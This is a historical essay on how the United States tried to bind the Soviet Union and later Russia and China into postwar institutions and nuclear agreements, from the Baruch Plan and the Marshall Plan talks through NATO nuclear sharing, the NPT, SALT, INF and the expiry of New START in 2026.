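The Soviet Union stayed out of the IMF, even though the founders had adjusted the rules to suit it and kept its place open for another year. Membership gave the IMF no influence over governments that answered to Moscow. Czechoslovakia was one of the 29 founding members, but according to the IMF's own history, cooperation stopped after a Stalinist government took power there in 1948. Poland withdrew in 1950.

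### The Security Council

The United Nations was the one offer that Moscow accepted. The Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In 1944 Soviet negotiators wanted the veto to cover everything, including the choice of what to discuss. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Stalin accepted a narrower veto that would not apply to procedure. A permanent member involved in a dispute would also not vote on proposals to settle it peacefully, but could still block any action against itself. The United States wanted a veto too, partly because it doubted that the Senate would approve a charter without one.

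The Soviet Union could accept this arrangement because it left each great power as free as before. Soviet delegates cast dozens of vetoes in the Council's first years, many of them to keep out new members that Moscow considered friendly to the West. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate began a boycott over the refusal to seat China's new communist government. He was therefore not there to use the veto that June, when the Council called on members to help South Korea, and he returned in August.

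### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The atomic bomb gave the United States the kind of temporary lead that Ikenberry thinks a victor can invest. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons and that no adequate defense against them existed. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, led them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war, was their main scientific voice.

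*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) gave the United States a self-interested reason to share control of atomic energy. It argued that the country was unlikely to strike first, so it would be at a disadvantage once other countries had the bomb, however strong it looked in 1946.

The consultants thought the obvious scheme would fail. Under it, governments would promise by treaty not to make bombs and would let inspectors check. But uranium mines and processing plants can supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess the purpose of legal work. The governments doing that work would also be rivals with good reason to cheat.

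The consultants proposed instead to give the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control uranium and thorium from the mine onward and run the plants that made bomb material. Governments and companies would keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Inspection would become much easier, because any government running such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its explanation. They also meant to spread the plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a large lead by seizing the ones on its soil.

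This plan called for the deepest of the four levels of tie, a pool of the assets themselves. It would also have included a rival, and it came four years before the Schuman proposal on coal and steel.

The plan would take effect in stages. Acheson's committee described four points at which the United States would release information, beginning with what other governments needed to judge the proposal. It estimated that this first release might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by a year. Knowledge of how to build the bomb would come last. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally work on explosives. The committee noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, and it left the date for stopping to a later American government.

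### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. In his speech of June 14, 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international Authority and proposed giving it sole rights to research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognize cheating.

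Baruch's main addition was a demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance for offenses such as holding a bomb, making bomb material without a license or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto these penalties. He reasoned that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

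Baruch also proposed that the United States disarm only after governments had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and established the punishments. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile as the treaty directed, and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. He named no dates, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which meant the Senate had to consent.

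Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. As Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington, Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones, which only the United States had.

| | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international Authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
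| American bombs | Disposed of after controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Checking | Inspection, and control of uranium from the mine onward | No inspectors, only a committee to discuss safeguards later |
| Punishment | Set in advance, with no veto | Left to national law and the Security Council, with the veto intact |

Each government had a sound reason to want the other to go first. The United States was bringing its army home while Soviet troops remained in Central Europe, and government historians at OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, attribute its refusal to give up the bomb without controls to that imbalance. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and managers while the Americans still had their bombs. Western governments would probably have had a majority in the Authority, which would have given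 them a say over Soviet power stations and industry. Foreign staff would also have seen parts of a country that relied on secrecy to hide its weakness.

Baruch's penalties did not make the American promise more credible. They applied to everyone on paper, but if the United States had refused to complete the last stage, the other members would have had to punish the only country with atomic bombs. France made a better offer in 1950, when it proposed to put its own coal and steel under a common authority at the same time as Germany's.

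American conduct that summer did not help the talks. In July the navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in front of invited foreign observers. In August, while the plan was still under discussion, Truman signed a law that barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working.

### The vote of December 1946

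The Soviet position began to change in October, according to *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay by the historian David Holloway based on Stalin's papers. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet side appeared to oppose any inspection at all. At the end of the month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would still apply. Molotov had meanwhile called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly and warned that other countries might acquire atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

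At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan had effectively failed, although debate continued into 1948. In June 1947 Moscow proposed that governments continue to run their own facilities while international inspectors regularly visited the declared ones. This proposal relied on verified limits instead of common ownership, and was closer to what later nuclear treaties adopted. Western governments judged it too weak.

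Acheson and Lilienthal thought that Baruch had spoiled the plan's chances by attacking the veto. Acheson considered the veto provision unnecessary, since a detected violation would give other governments all the warning they could use, and no veto could stop them from acting together outside the Council. He was probably right, but it is doubtful that a milder plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway believes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not show they considered agreement possible or even wanted it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection, but the date of the crash program supports it.

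The American lead therefore gave the United States less bargaining power than Ikenberry's theory might suggest. The states that accepted American terms in these years could not quickly provide for themselves what the United States offered. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could expect its own bomb within a few years, and tested one in August 1949. The Baruch Plan would have required it to give up that prospect first, in exchange for a later American concession.

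### The Marshall Plan talks

George Marshall offered aid to Europe on June 5, 1947, after American and Soviet officials had spent months failing to agree on Germany. Moscow still took the offer seriously. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) uses then newly opened Soviet archives to reconstruct, almost day by day, how Moscow decided to reject it.

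Molotov received conflicting advice. Nikolai Novikov, the ambassador in Washington, warned him that the Americans were building a Western bloc against the Soviet Union. The economist Evgenii Varga predicted a slump in the United States, with production falling by a fifth and ten million people out of work, and concluded that the Americans had to lend abroad to sell their surplus goods. If so, the Soviet Union might get credits without accepting political conditions. On June 22 Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part. He then went to Paris with a delegation of more than a hundred people, which suggests he did not go just to refuse.

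LSE's *Instructions to the Soviet Delegation at the Meeting of Foreign Secretaries* (1947) contains a draft of the delegation's orders. The delegates were to find out how much money was on offer and on what terms. They were to oppose foreign inspectors in countries receiving aid and any European plan that would hold back industry in Eastern Europe. They were not to discuss German resources until the powers had settled German reparations, the goods and equipment owed to Moscow for war damage. They were also to resist giving the IMF and the World Bank a role, arguing that not every European member of the United Nations belonged to them, and to press for a UN commission that included the Soviet Union. Because Moscow had not joined the Bretton Woods institutions, it now had a reason to exclude them from European recovery.

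The talks broke down over planning. Britain and France wanted a committee to examine each country's needs and resources and fit them into a single program. Molotov wanted each government to list its own needs, with the combined total sent to Washington. He called the committee a threat to national sovereignty. The Western Europeans also disliked outside scrutiny, but they agreed to plan together when the Americans insisted.

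On June 30 Molotov received a cable based on the work of Soviet spies in London. It gave a mostly accurate account of what the American official Will Clayton had agreed with British ministers a few days earlier. The program would run outside the United Nations, Germany would be central to it, and the two governments would oppose reparations from current German production. Molotov denounced the Western plan on July 2 and left.

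Moscow first wanted its allies to attend the next conference, disrupt it and walk out with as many other delegations as possible. Within days Stalin decided that this was too dangerous. Czechoslovakia had already accepted its invitation, and Stalin met its leaders in Moscow on July 9. According to the Czechoslovak record printed in *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan*, he told them that the credits were uncertain and that the great powers were using the offer of credits to form a Western bloc and isolate the Soviet Union. The Czechoslovak government withdrew its acceptance the next day.

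### Were the offers meant to be accepted?

The evidence that the West was insincere is strongest for the Marshall Plan. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. They invited Molotov mainly because leaving him out would have caused trouble with the large communist parties in France and Italy. British officials recorded that the American government would be content to start with Western Europe alone.

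Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe argued in 2005 that American policy did as much as Soviet policy, and perhaps more, to divide Europe. They held that Stalin knew his country could not win a long economic contest and did not want a split, which more flexible terms in Paris might have prevented. Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, replied that they had ignored Germany, whose division was under way well before Marshall's speech, and had no new Soviet evidence that Stalin was ready to cooperate. He also pointed to Hungary, where Moscow-backed communists had driven Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy into exile just before Marshall spoke.

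George Kennan, head of the State Department's planning staff, had advised Marshall to "play it straight" and make at least a token offer to all of Europe. Bischof takes this as a sign that American officials were less united than Cox and Kennedy-Pipe assume. But governments make token offers when they expect a refusal, so Kennan's advice is weak evidence for Bischof's view.

Parrish and Narinsky read the archives differently. Parrish calls the episode a tragedy in which each government acted to protect what it held and mistook the other's defense for an attack. He thinks Stalin hoped for limited cooperation until July 1947. Narinsky puts more weight on the Soviet orders to Molotov not to let the conference assess national resources, and concludes that they ruled out an agreement before the talks began.

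His point seems decisive to me on the narrow question of Paris.

Even a sincere invitation on the same terms would probably have failed, because Congress would not pay for another round of separate national loans and Moscow would accept nothing else. What Stalin wanted more broadly is still unclear, because most of his papers on foreign policy were closed when these historians wrote.

American offers to include the Soviet Union became less sincere over the period. White changed the IMF's rules to bring the Soviet Union in. Baruch offered to share the bomb, but on terms that kept the United States ahead until the last stage. By 1947 Western ministers were hoping that Moscow would refuse to join the Marshall Plan. Soviet objections changed much less. Moscow accepted a seat with a veto and resisted arrangements that let outsiders examine its economy or outvote it. That fits Ikenberry's view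 that closed governments are hard to bind, and adds a reason for it, since a government that depends on secrecy gives up more by letting outsiders examine its economy.

### Containment

Kennan had reached his conclusions about Soviet cooperation over a year before the Paris talks. Early in 1946, the Treasury wanted to know why the Soviet Union would not join the IMF and the World Bank. Kennan, then the senior diplomat at the Moscow embassy, replied that February with a broader account of Soviet behavior in a cable now known as the Long Telegram. Soviet leaders, he wrote, needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, so Western goodwill could not win their trust. They would join international bodies only where they saw a chance to extend their own power or weaken others. But they would usually retreat when they met strong resistance.

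If Kennan was right, no offer of binding could have worked, because the Soviet government's fear of the West came from its needs at home. Washington would have to wait for that government to change.

In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece, whose government was fighting a communist insurgency, and for Turkey, which was under Soviet pressure. He declared that the United States should support free peoples resisting subjugation by armed minorities or outside pressure, a promise known as the Truman Doctrine. Kennan thought the doctrine far too sweeping. That July, in an article signed "X", he called for a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Russian expansion. He expected steady pressure to lead in time to the break-up or gradual mellowing of Soviet power.

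Kennan later said that he had meant mainly political and economic resistance. His successor, Paul Nitze, gave containment a more military form. After the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, Nitze's team wrote NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces. NSC-68 rejected preventive war and argued that there was no prospect of effective international control of atomic energy until Soviet policy changed drastically. Truman held off on the build-up until North Korea invaded the South, after which American military spending more than tripled.

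### Two orders

Ikenberry argues that the United States built two orders after the war. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing *After Victory*, describes a containment order in which the United States met the communist bloc with economic, political and military power, and a Western order in which it and its partners settled their disputes through common rules and institutions.

The Western order and containment had separate origins. Ikenberry traces the Western order to the 1930s, when Germany, Japan and Britain were each building trading blocs and American strategists concluded that the United States could not remain a great power if it were confined to the Western Hemisphere. Containment came later, but by the late 1940s the two had merged. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whom Ikenberry cites, thought the Soviet threat held the capitalist economies together. American military protection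 gave Japan and Western Europe a security reason to open their markets, and the alliance helped settle their trade quarrels. Ikenberry accepts much of this but thinks binding explains more of the order's appeal after the threat had gone.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, went further than Gilpin. He argued in Foreign Affairs in 2018 that a cold war between two opposed powers, not a liberal order, defined the first four decades of the long postwar peace.

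The events of 1946 to 1948 support Gilpin's argument about money. Congress came close to rejecting the 1946 loan to Britain, and fear of the Soviet Union helped it pass. Marshall aid also met resistance in Congress, which became easier to overcome after the communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Without the Cold War, the open economy that American planners had designed before it began might have lacked the funds to work.

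Soviet absence also allowed deeper cooperation within the Western institutions. While the four occupying powers governed Germany jointly, Moscow could block any plan for German recovery. If it had joined the Marshall Plan organization, which made decisions unanimously, it could have blocked the whole program. The Western governments could put western Germany at the center of European recovery only because the Soviet Union was absent.

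Before the summer of 1947, coalition governments with varying numbers of non-communists still held office in much of Eastern Europe. Parrish concludes that the Marshall Plan persuaded Stalin to remove them, because Polish and Czechoslovak interest in American money had shown how incomplete his control was. In Ikenberry's account of 1990, Western institutions helped to reassure Moscow, but by then the Soviet leadership had stopped trying to hold Eastern Europe by force. In 1947 Stalin still meant to keep the region, and the prospect of a Western bloc with money to lend alarmed him.

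## Cold War nuclear arrangements with allies and with the Soviet Union

After the Baruch Plan failed and the Soviet Union built its own bomb, the United States had to manage nuclear weapons with both its allies and its rival. The allies wanted protection and some say over weapons that might explode on their soil, while the Soviet Union could build whatever the United States refused to share. Over the next four decades, the allies came to take part in American nuclear planning. The Soviet Union accepted limits that each side could verify, but the two countries did not share decision-making.

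### Britain

British scientists helped build the first bomb, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 Britain and the United States each promised not to use it against a third country without the other's consent. The law that Truman signed in August 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, along with every other country. Most members of Congress had never heard of the wartime agreement. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

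Two events in the autumn of 1957 ended the cut-off. In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. In November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress then allowed the government to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself, a condition only Britain met. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958 and began to exchange designs, and later nuclear materials. From 1963 the United States also sold Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines, and Britain made the warheads.

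Britain assigned these submarines to NATO but could withdraw them if it judged that supreme national interests were at stake, and its prime minister could fire the missiles without American permission. No other ally had such terms. The United States gave up little by sharing secrets with a country that had already worked most of them out, and gained influence over a force that now depended on American missiles.

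### American warheads in Europe

Most allies had no nuclear weapons of their own. The United States sent its first atomic weapons to Europe in September 1954 to offset the larger Soviet armies, and after Sputnik, NATO's leaders agreed to keep stocks of warheads there. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, explains that a host government had to agree before any warheads arrived. Its forces could train for nuclear missions and operate the aircraft, guns and missiles that would deliver the warheads. But American personnel kept custody of the warheads, and nobody could fit or arm one until the president released it to NATO's American commander.

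An ally could therefore veto the use of weapons assigned to its own aircraft by keeping those aircraft on the ground. It could not launch the weapons alone or stop the United States from firing those that American forces carried. The stock numbered in the thousands by 1960. NATO had eleven types of nuclear weapon in Europe in 1971 and one by 2017.

### The Multilateral Force

By the early 1960s American officials feared that more allies would follow Britain and France in building nuclear weapons. France had tested its first bomb in 1960. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy in February 1963 that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. American and Soviet officials worried most about West Germany.

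The Multilateral Force was meant to satisfy the Germans without giving them nuclear weapons of their own. In December 1960 the United States offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles if the Europeans could devise a way to manage them, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. Kennedy later switched to surface ships. *An Analysis of the MLF* describes a version with 25 ships resembling merchant vessels, each carrying eight missiles and a crew drawn from several countries. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) that NATO or the participating governments would own the ships and missiles jointly. The United States would have kept an absolute veto over firing.

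The members would thus have pooled the weapons but not the decision to use them. Few governments liked the plan. France saw it as a way to strengthen American leadership and draw West Germany away from Paris. Britain disliked the idea of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons and proposed a different force, partly to spread the cost of its own nuclear force. Soviet officials doubted that the veto would last. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, predicted in April 1963 that West Germany would first press to replace unanimity with majority voting.

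Chancellor Ludwig Erhard of West Germany added to these fears by suggesting that Bonn and Washington might share weapons between themselves if the plan fell through. In December 1964 President Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies to agree. He then leaked the classified order to a newspaper so that Moscow and the plan's supporters in the State Department would notice.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

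McNamara offered the allies consultation as a substitute. In December 1966 NATO's ministers created the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington the following April. The group had only seven seats until 1979, when it opened to all participating allies. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany held permanent seats, and other members took turns in the remaining three. France has never joined. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, the members decide by consensus, and the United States chairs the group's senior advisory body.

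At the first meeting, ministers noted that allies now had a chance to exert "a direct influence on nuclear planning", according to the communiqué (NATO, 1967). Allies could discuss which weapons to keep in Europe, what targets to plan for and when NATO might use nuclear weapons first, but they had no vote on a launch. NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation before use only if time and circumstances allowed.

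The allies influenced at least one major decision. In 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained that American talks with Moscow ignored the new Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. Allied officials worked out a response through the planning group's advisory body, and in December 1979 NATO agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. The European governments insisted on the offer because they had to defend the deployment to hostile publics.

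### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The agreement placed no limits on either side and required no verification. The line used teletype because written messages left less room for translation mistakes than telephone calls.

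The main early use of the Moscow–Washington hotline came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that the American planes heading toward the ship were going to help its crew. Moscow might otherwise have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention. The hotline is a common model for proposed AI alert channels between Washington and Beijing.

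### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Both superpowers also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and their allies were among the most likely to try. In October 1963 Khrushchev told the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's existing arrangements if a treaty kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces.

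The Soviet draft of the nonproliferation treaty, from September 1965, would have barred states without nuclear weapons from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of such weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, thought that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, but guessed that Moscow might drop the wording if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. A small group of American and Soviet diplomats made roughly that trade in New York in September 1966, after about a week of negotiating the first two articles word by word. The Soviets dropped language that threatened consultation and training, and the Americans accepted a ban on transferring weapons through a group of states, which ended the Multilateral Force for good. In April 1967 the Americans handed over a written list of what they thought the text still allowed, and the Soviet delegation let it stand without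 comment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to pass weapons on. All other members promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspectors at their civil nuclear plants. The treaty did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to accept inspections.

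Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, that their two countries could not force others to sign but would have far more influence over them if they agreed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) compares the arrangement to a cartel in which the superpowers together pressured the holdouts, and could do so because most states complied willingly. In a discussion in ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti instead attributes the American shift toward non-proliferation to the Soviet Union's gradual achievement of parity, and stresses Soviet concern about West Germany.

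Ikenberry's two conditions do not rule out rivals cooperating to put pressure on third states. Neither superpower much wanted to give its allies nuclear weapons, and each promised not to in exchange for the same promise from the other.

### Mutual vulnerability and the agreements of 1972

The superpowers could not agree to limit their own weapons until the Soviet Union caught up. In 1962 it had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and its leaders would not accept limits that kept it behind. By about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Each side could now survive a surprise attack with enough weapons left, especially on submarines, to destroy the attacker's cities. McNamara's analysts had calculated that about 400 one-megaton warheads would kill nearly a third of the Soviet Union's population and destroy most of its industry.

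Suppose that each side has 2,000 warheads and that a surprise attack would destroy four-fifths of the victim's. The victim would still have 400 to strike back with. If the attacker had secretly built a tenth more than a treaty allowed, it might destroy a few dozen more, but hundreds would still land in retaliation. Small-scale cheating would therefore gain little. Neither government has to trust the other very far, because it only needs to notice a large violation in time to respond. The negotiators of 1946 faced the opposite problem. Almost no country had bombs, so one hidden bomb would have mattered enormously, and a treaty had to detect every violation.

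Missile defenses could undermine deterrence. Interceptors able to stop 300 warheads would do little against a first strike of 2,000 but would stop most of a retaliatory strike of 400. The side that had them might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. When Johnson and McNamara made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he answered that defenses saved lives and that offensive weapons were the ones to limit. By 1972 Moscow had accepted most of the American argument.

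The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed on the same day in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two countries cut this to one site each in 1974. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it had more bombers and was already putting several warheads on each missile.

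| Agreement | Limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No transfer of nuclear weapons, and no new nuclear-armed states among the members | International inspectors, but only in states without nuclear weapons |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two sites of 100 interceptors each; one site from 1974 | Satellites, and a commission for complaints |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based launchers; up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Satellites, and the same commission |
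| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Inspectors on site until 2001, and satellites |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, and satellites |

Disputes over inspection had blocked earlier talks, but satellites let each side count the other's weapons from orbit. Rusk told Soviet diplomats in 1965 that American society was so open that Moscow already knew almost everything it needed, so demanding inspections amounted to asking the Soviet Union for a one-sided concession. Dobrynin had replied to a similar demand that the two intelligence services could do the checking themselves. The 1972 agreements relied on this kind of checking, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide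 the weapons they were counting.

For the same reason, democracy mattered less here than in Ikenberry's account of alliances. A foreign government can count missile silos from orbit without following debates in a legislature, but only if the weapons are large and hard to move, as silos and submarines under construction are.

### The INF Treaty

The missiles that NATO and the Soviet Union deployed in Europe after 1979 were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the INF Treaty of December 1987, the two sides banned the whole class, which made compliance easier to check because any missile found was a violation. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also stationed inspectors for years outside a missile factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

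Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these checks while he was opening up the country's political system, so the treaty is weak evidence that a closed government will let foreign inspectors in.

West Germany owned 72 older Pershing missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. The INF Treaty did not cover them, but the Soviet Union wanted them eliminated. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed this obstacle to an agreement in August 1987 by promising to scrap them. Allies without nuclear weapons thus had a part in agreements between the superpowers, and influenced the American position in a way that Soviet officials could not.

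### Withdrawal in 2002 and 2019

Both treaties allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001 because he wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia was by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Both countries' legislatures had approved START II, but the treaty had not taken effect because Russia had attached conditions that the United States never met. In 2018 Putin presented new long-range weapons as Russia's reply to American missile defenses.

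The INF Treaty broke down after its inspections ended. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and neither side could call on inspectors to settle the matter. China had never joined the treaty and had many missiles in the banned ranges, which gave the Trump administration a second reason to leave. The United States tested a ground-launched missile in August 2019, sixteen days after its withdrawal took effect.

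In both cases the United States withdrew once the other party was no longer its only concern. A bilateral limit lasts while each government is concerned mainly with the other, and this became less true of the United States after 1991.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only when it is not needed, because governments hostile enough to need it will not agree to it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually keep treaties, but mainly because the treaties they sign require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

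The 1972 agreements fit this view fairly well. The United States had stopped adding long-range missiles in 1967. It completed only one defensive site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to close it within months of its opening in 1975 because it was costly and easy to overwhelm. The launcher freeze did not cover warheads, and both countries added thousands during the 1970s.

Other evidence is harder to explain away. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow defended it for years, then admitted in 1989 that it was a violation and tore it down at considerable expense. The INF Treaty eliminated missiles that both sides had just paid for. *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that agreements at their best give governments predictability and help them avoid dangerous and costly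 buildups. On this view, a government keeps within a limit because it can see that its rival has done the same, which it could not know without the treaty.

The two views partly agree. Few treaties took away anything a superpower badly wanted, and each lasted only as long as both governments saw a benefit. But an interest in restraint is not always enough, because each side must also know that the other will hold back too. The treaties' main contribution was to provide that assurance, which depended on verification.

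### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces. Its verification measures broke down before its limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and a month later a senior diplomat announced that it had stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia still promised to keep to the limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 but had made no large-scale breach (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*).

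In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wanted a new treaty covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and also wanted to address China's growing arsenal. Russia has said it will respect the old limits as long as the United States does. RFE/RL reported that an American official denied in February that any "gentlemen's agreement" existed.

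*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday". On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limit and no date. Putin said afterward that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

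Neither country has announced an increase beyond the old limits. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that the United States had not done so, but accused it of being ready to load stored warheads onto its missiles, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Гатилов* (2026). This gives some support to the view that interests mattered more than treaties. But less than a year has passed, and without inspections or shared data each side's estimate of the other's warheads will become less accurate.

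Lewis (2026) proposes in *The 700 Club* that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents simply pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The last American and Russian figures, from 2022, were 659 and 540, and Lewis estimates China's total at about 492, or 642 if it fills all its silos. Countries can count these weapons by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspectors. It would not cap warheads. The United States had 3,748 warheads in 2023, Russia now has about 4,600 by an American estimate, and China has somewhat more than 600.

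China has long refused to negotiate until the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that demand in Shenzhen, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News on the morning of the summit that when the Chinese are asked to stop building weapons, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. He called that "a hard thing" to do.

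## Russia and China in Western-led institutions after the Cold War

Cold War arms treaties limited Soviet weapons but left the Soviet Union outside the institutions that tied the Western states together. After 1989 the United States and its allies tried to bring Russia and China, which they had never occupied, into these institutions. Russia was losing power quickly and needed loans. China was still poor, but its economy was growing about 10 percent a year, and Western companies wanted to sell and invest there.

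### Why Moscow accepted a united Germany in NATO

Within weeks of the Berlin Wall's opening in November 1989, Chancellor Helmut Kohl was pressing to unite the two German states. The Soviet Union could have made this very difficult because it had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and, as one of the four victors of 1945, a legal say in any final settlement. President George H. W. Bush wanted the united country to belong to NATO. Senior Soviet officials called this "politically and psychologically unacceptable" in their instructions for the talks of May 1990, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2020), a research group in Washington, published. By mid-July the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had accepted NATO membership for a united Germany.

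Ikenberry argues that Western institutions made it easier for Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany in NATO. The new state would be stronger than either half, but its forces would serve under NATO's command, and the United States was used to working with allies through common rules. In Ikenberry's view, Soviet leaders therefore agreed sooner, and on terms more favorable to the West, than they otherwise would have.

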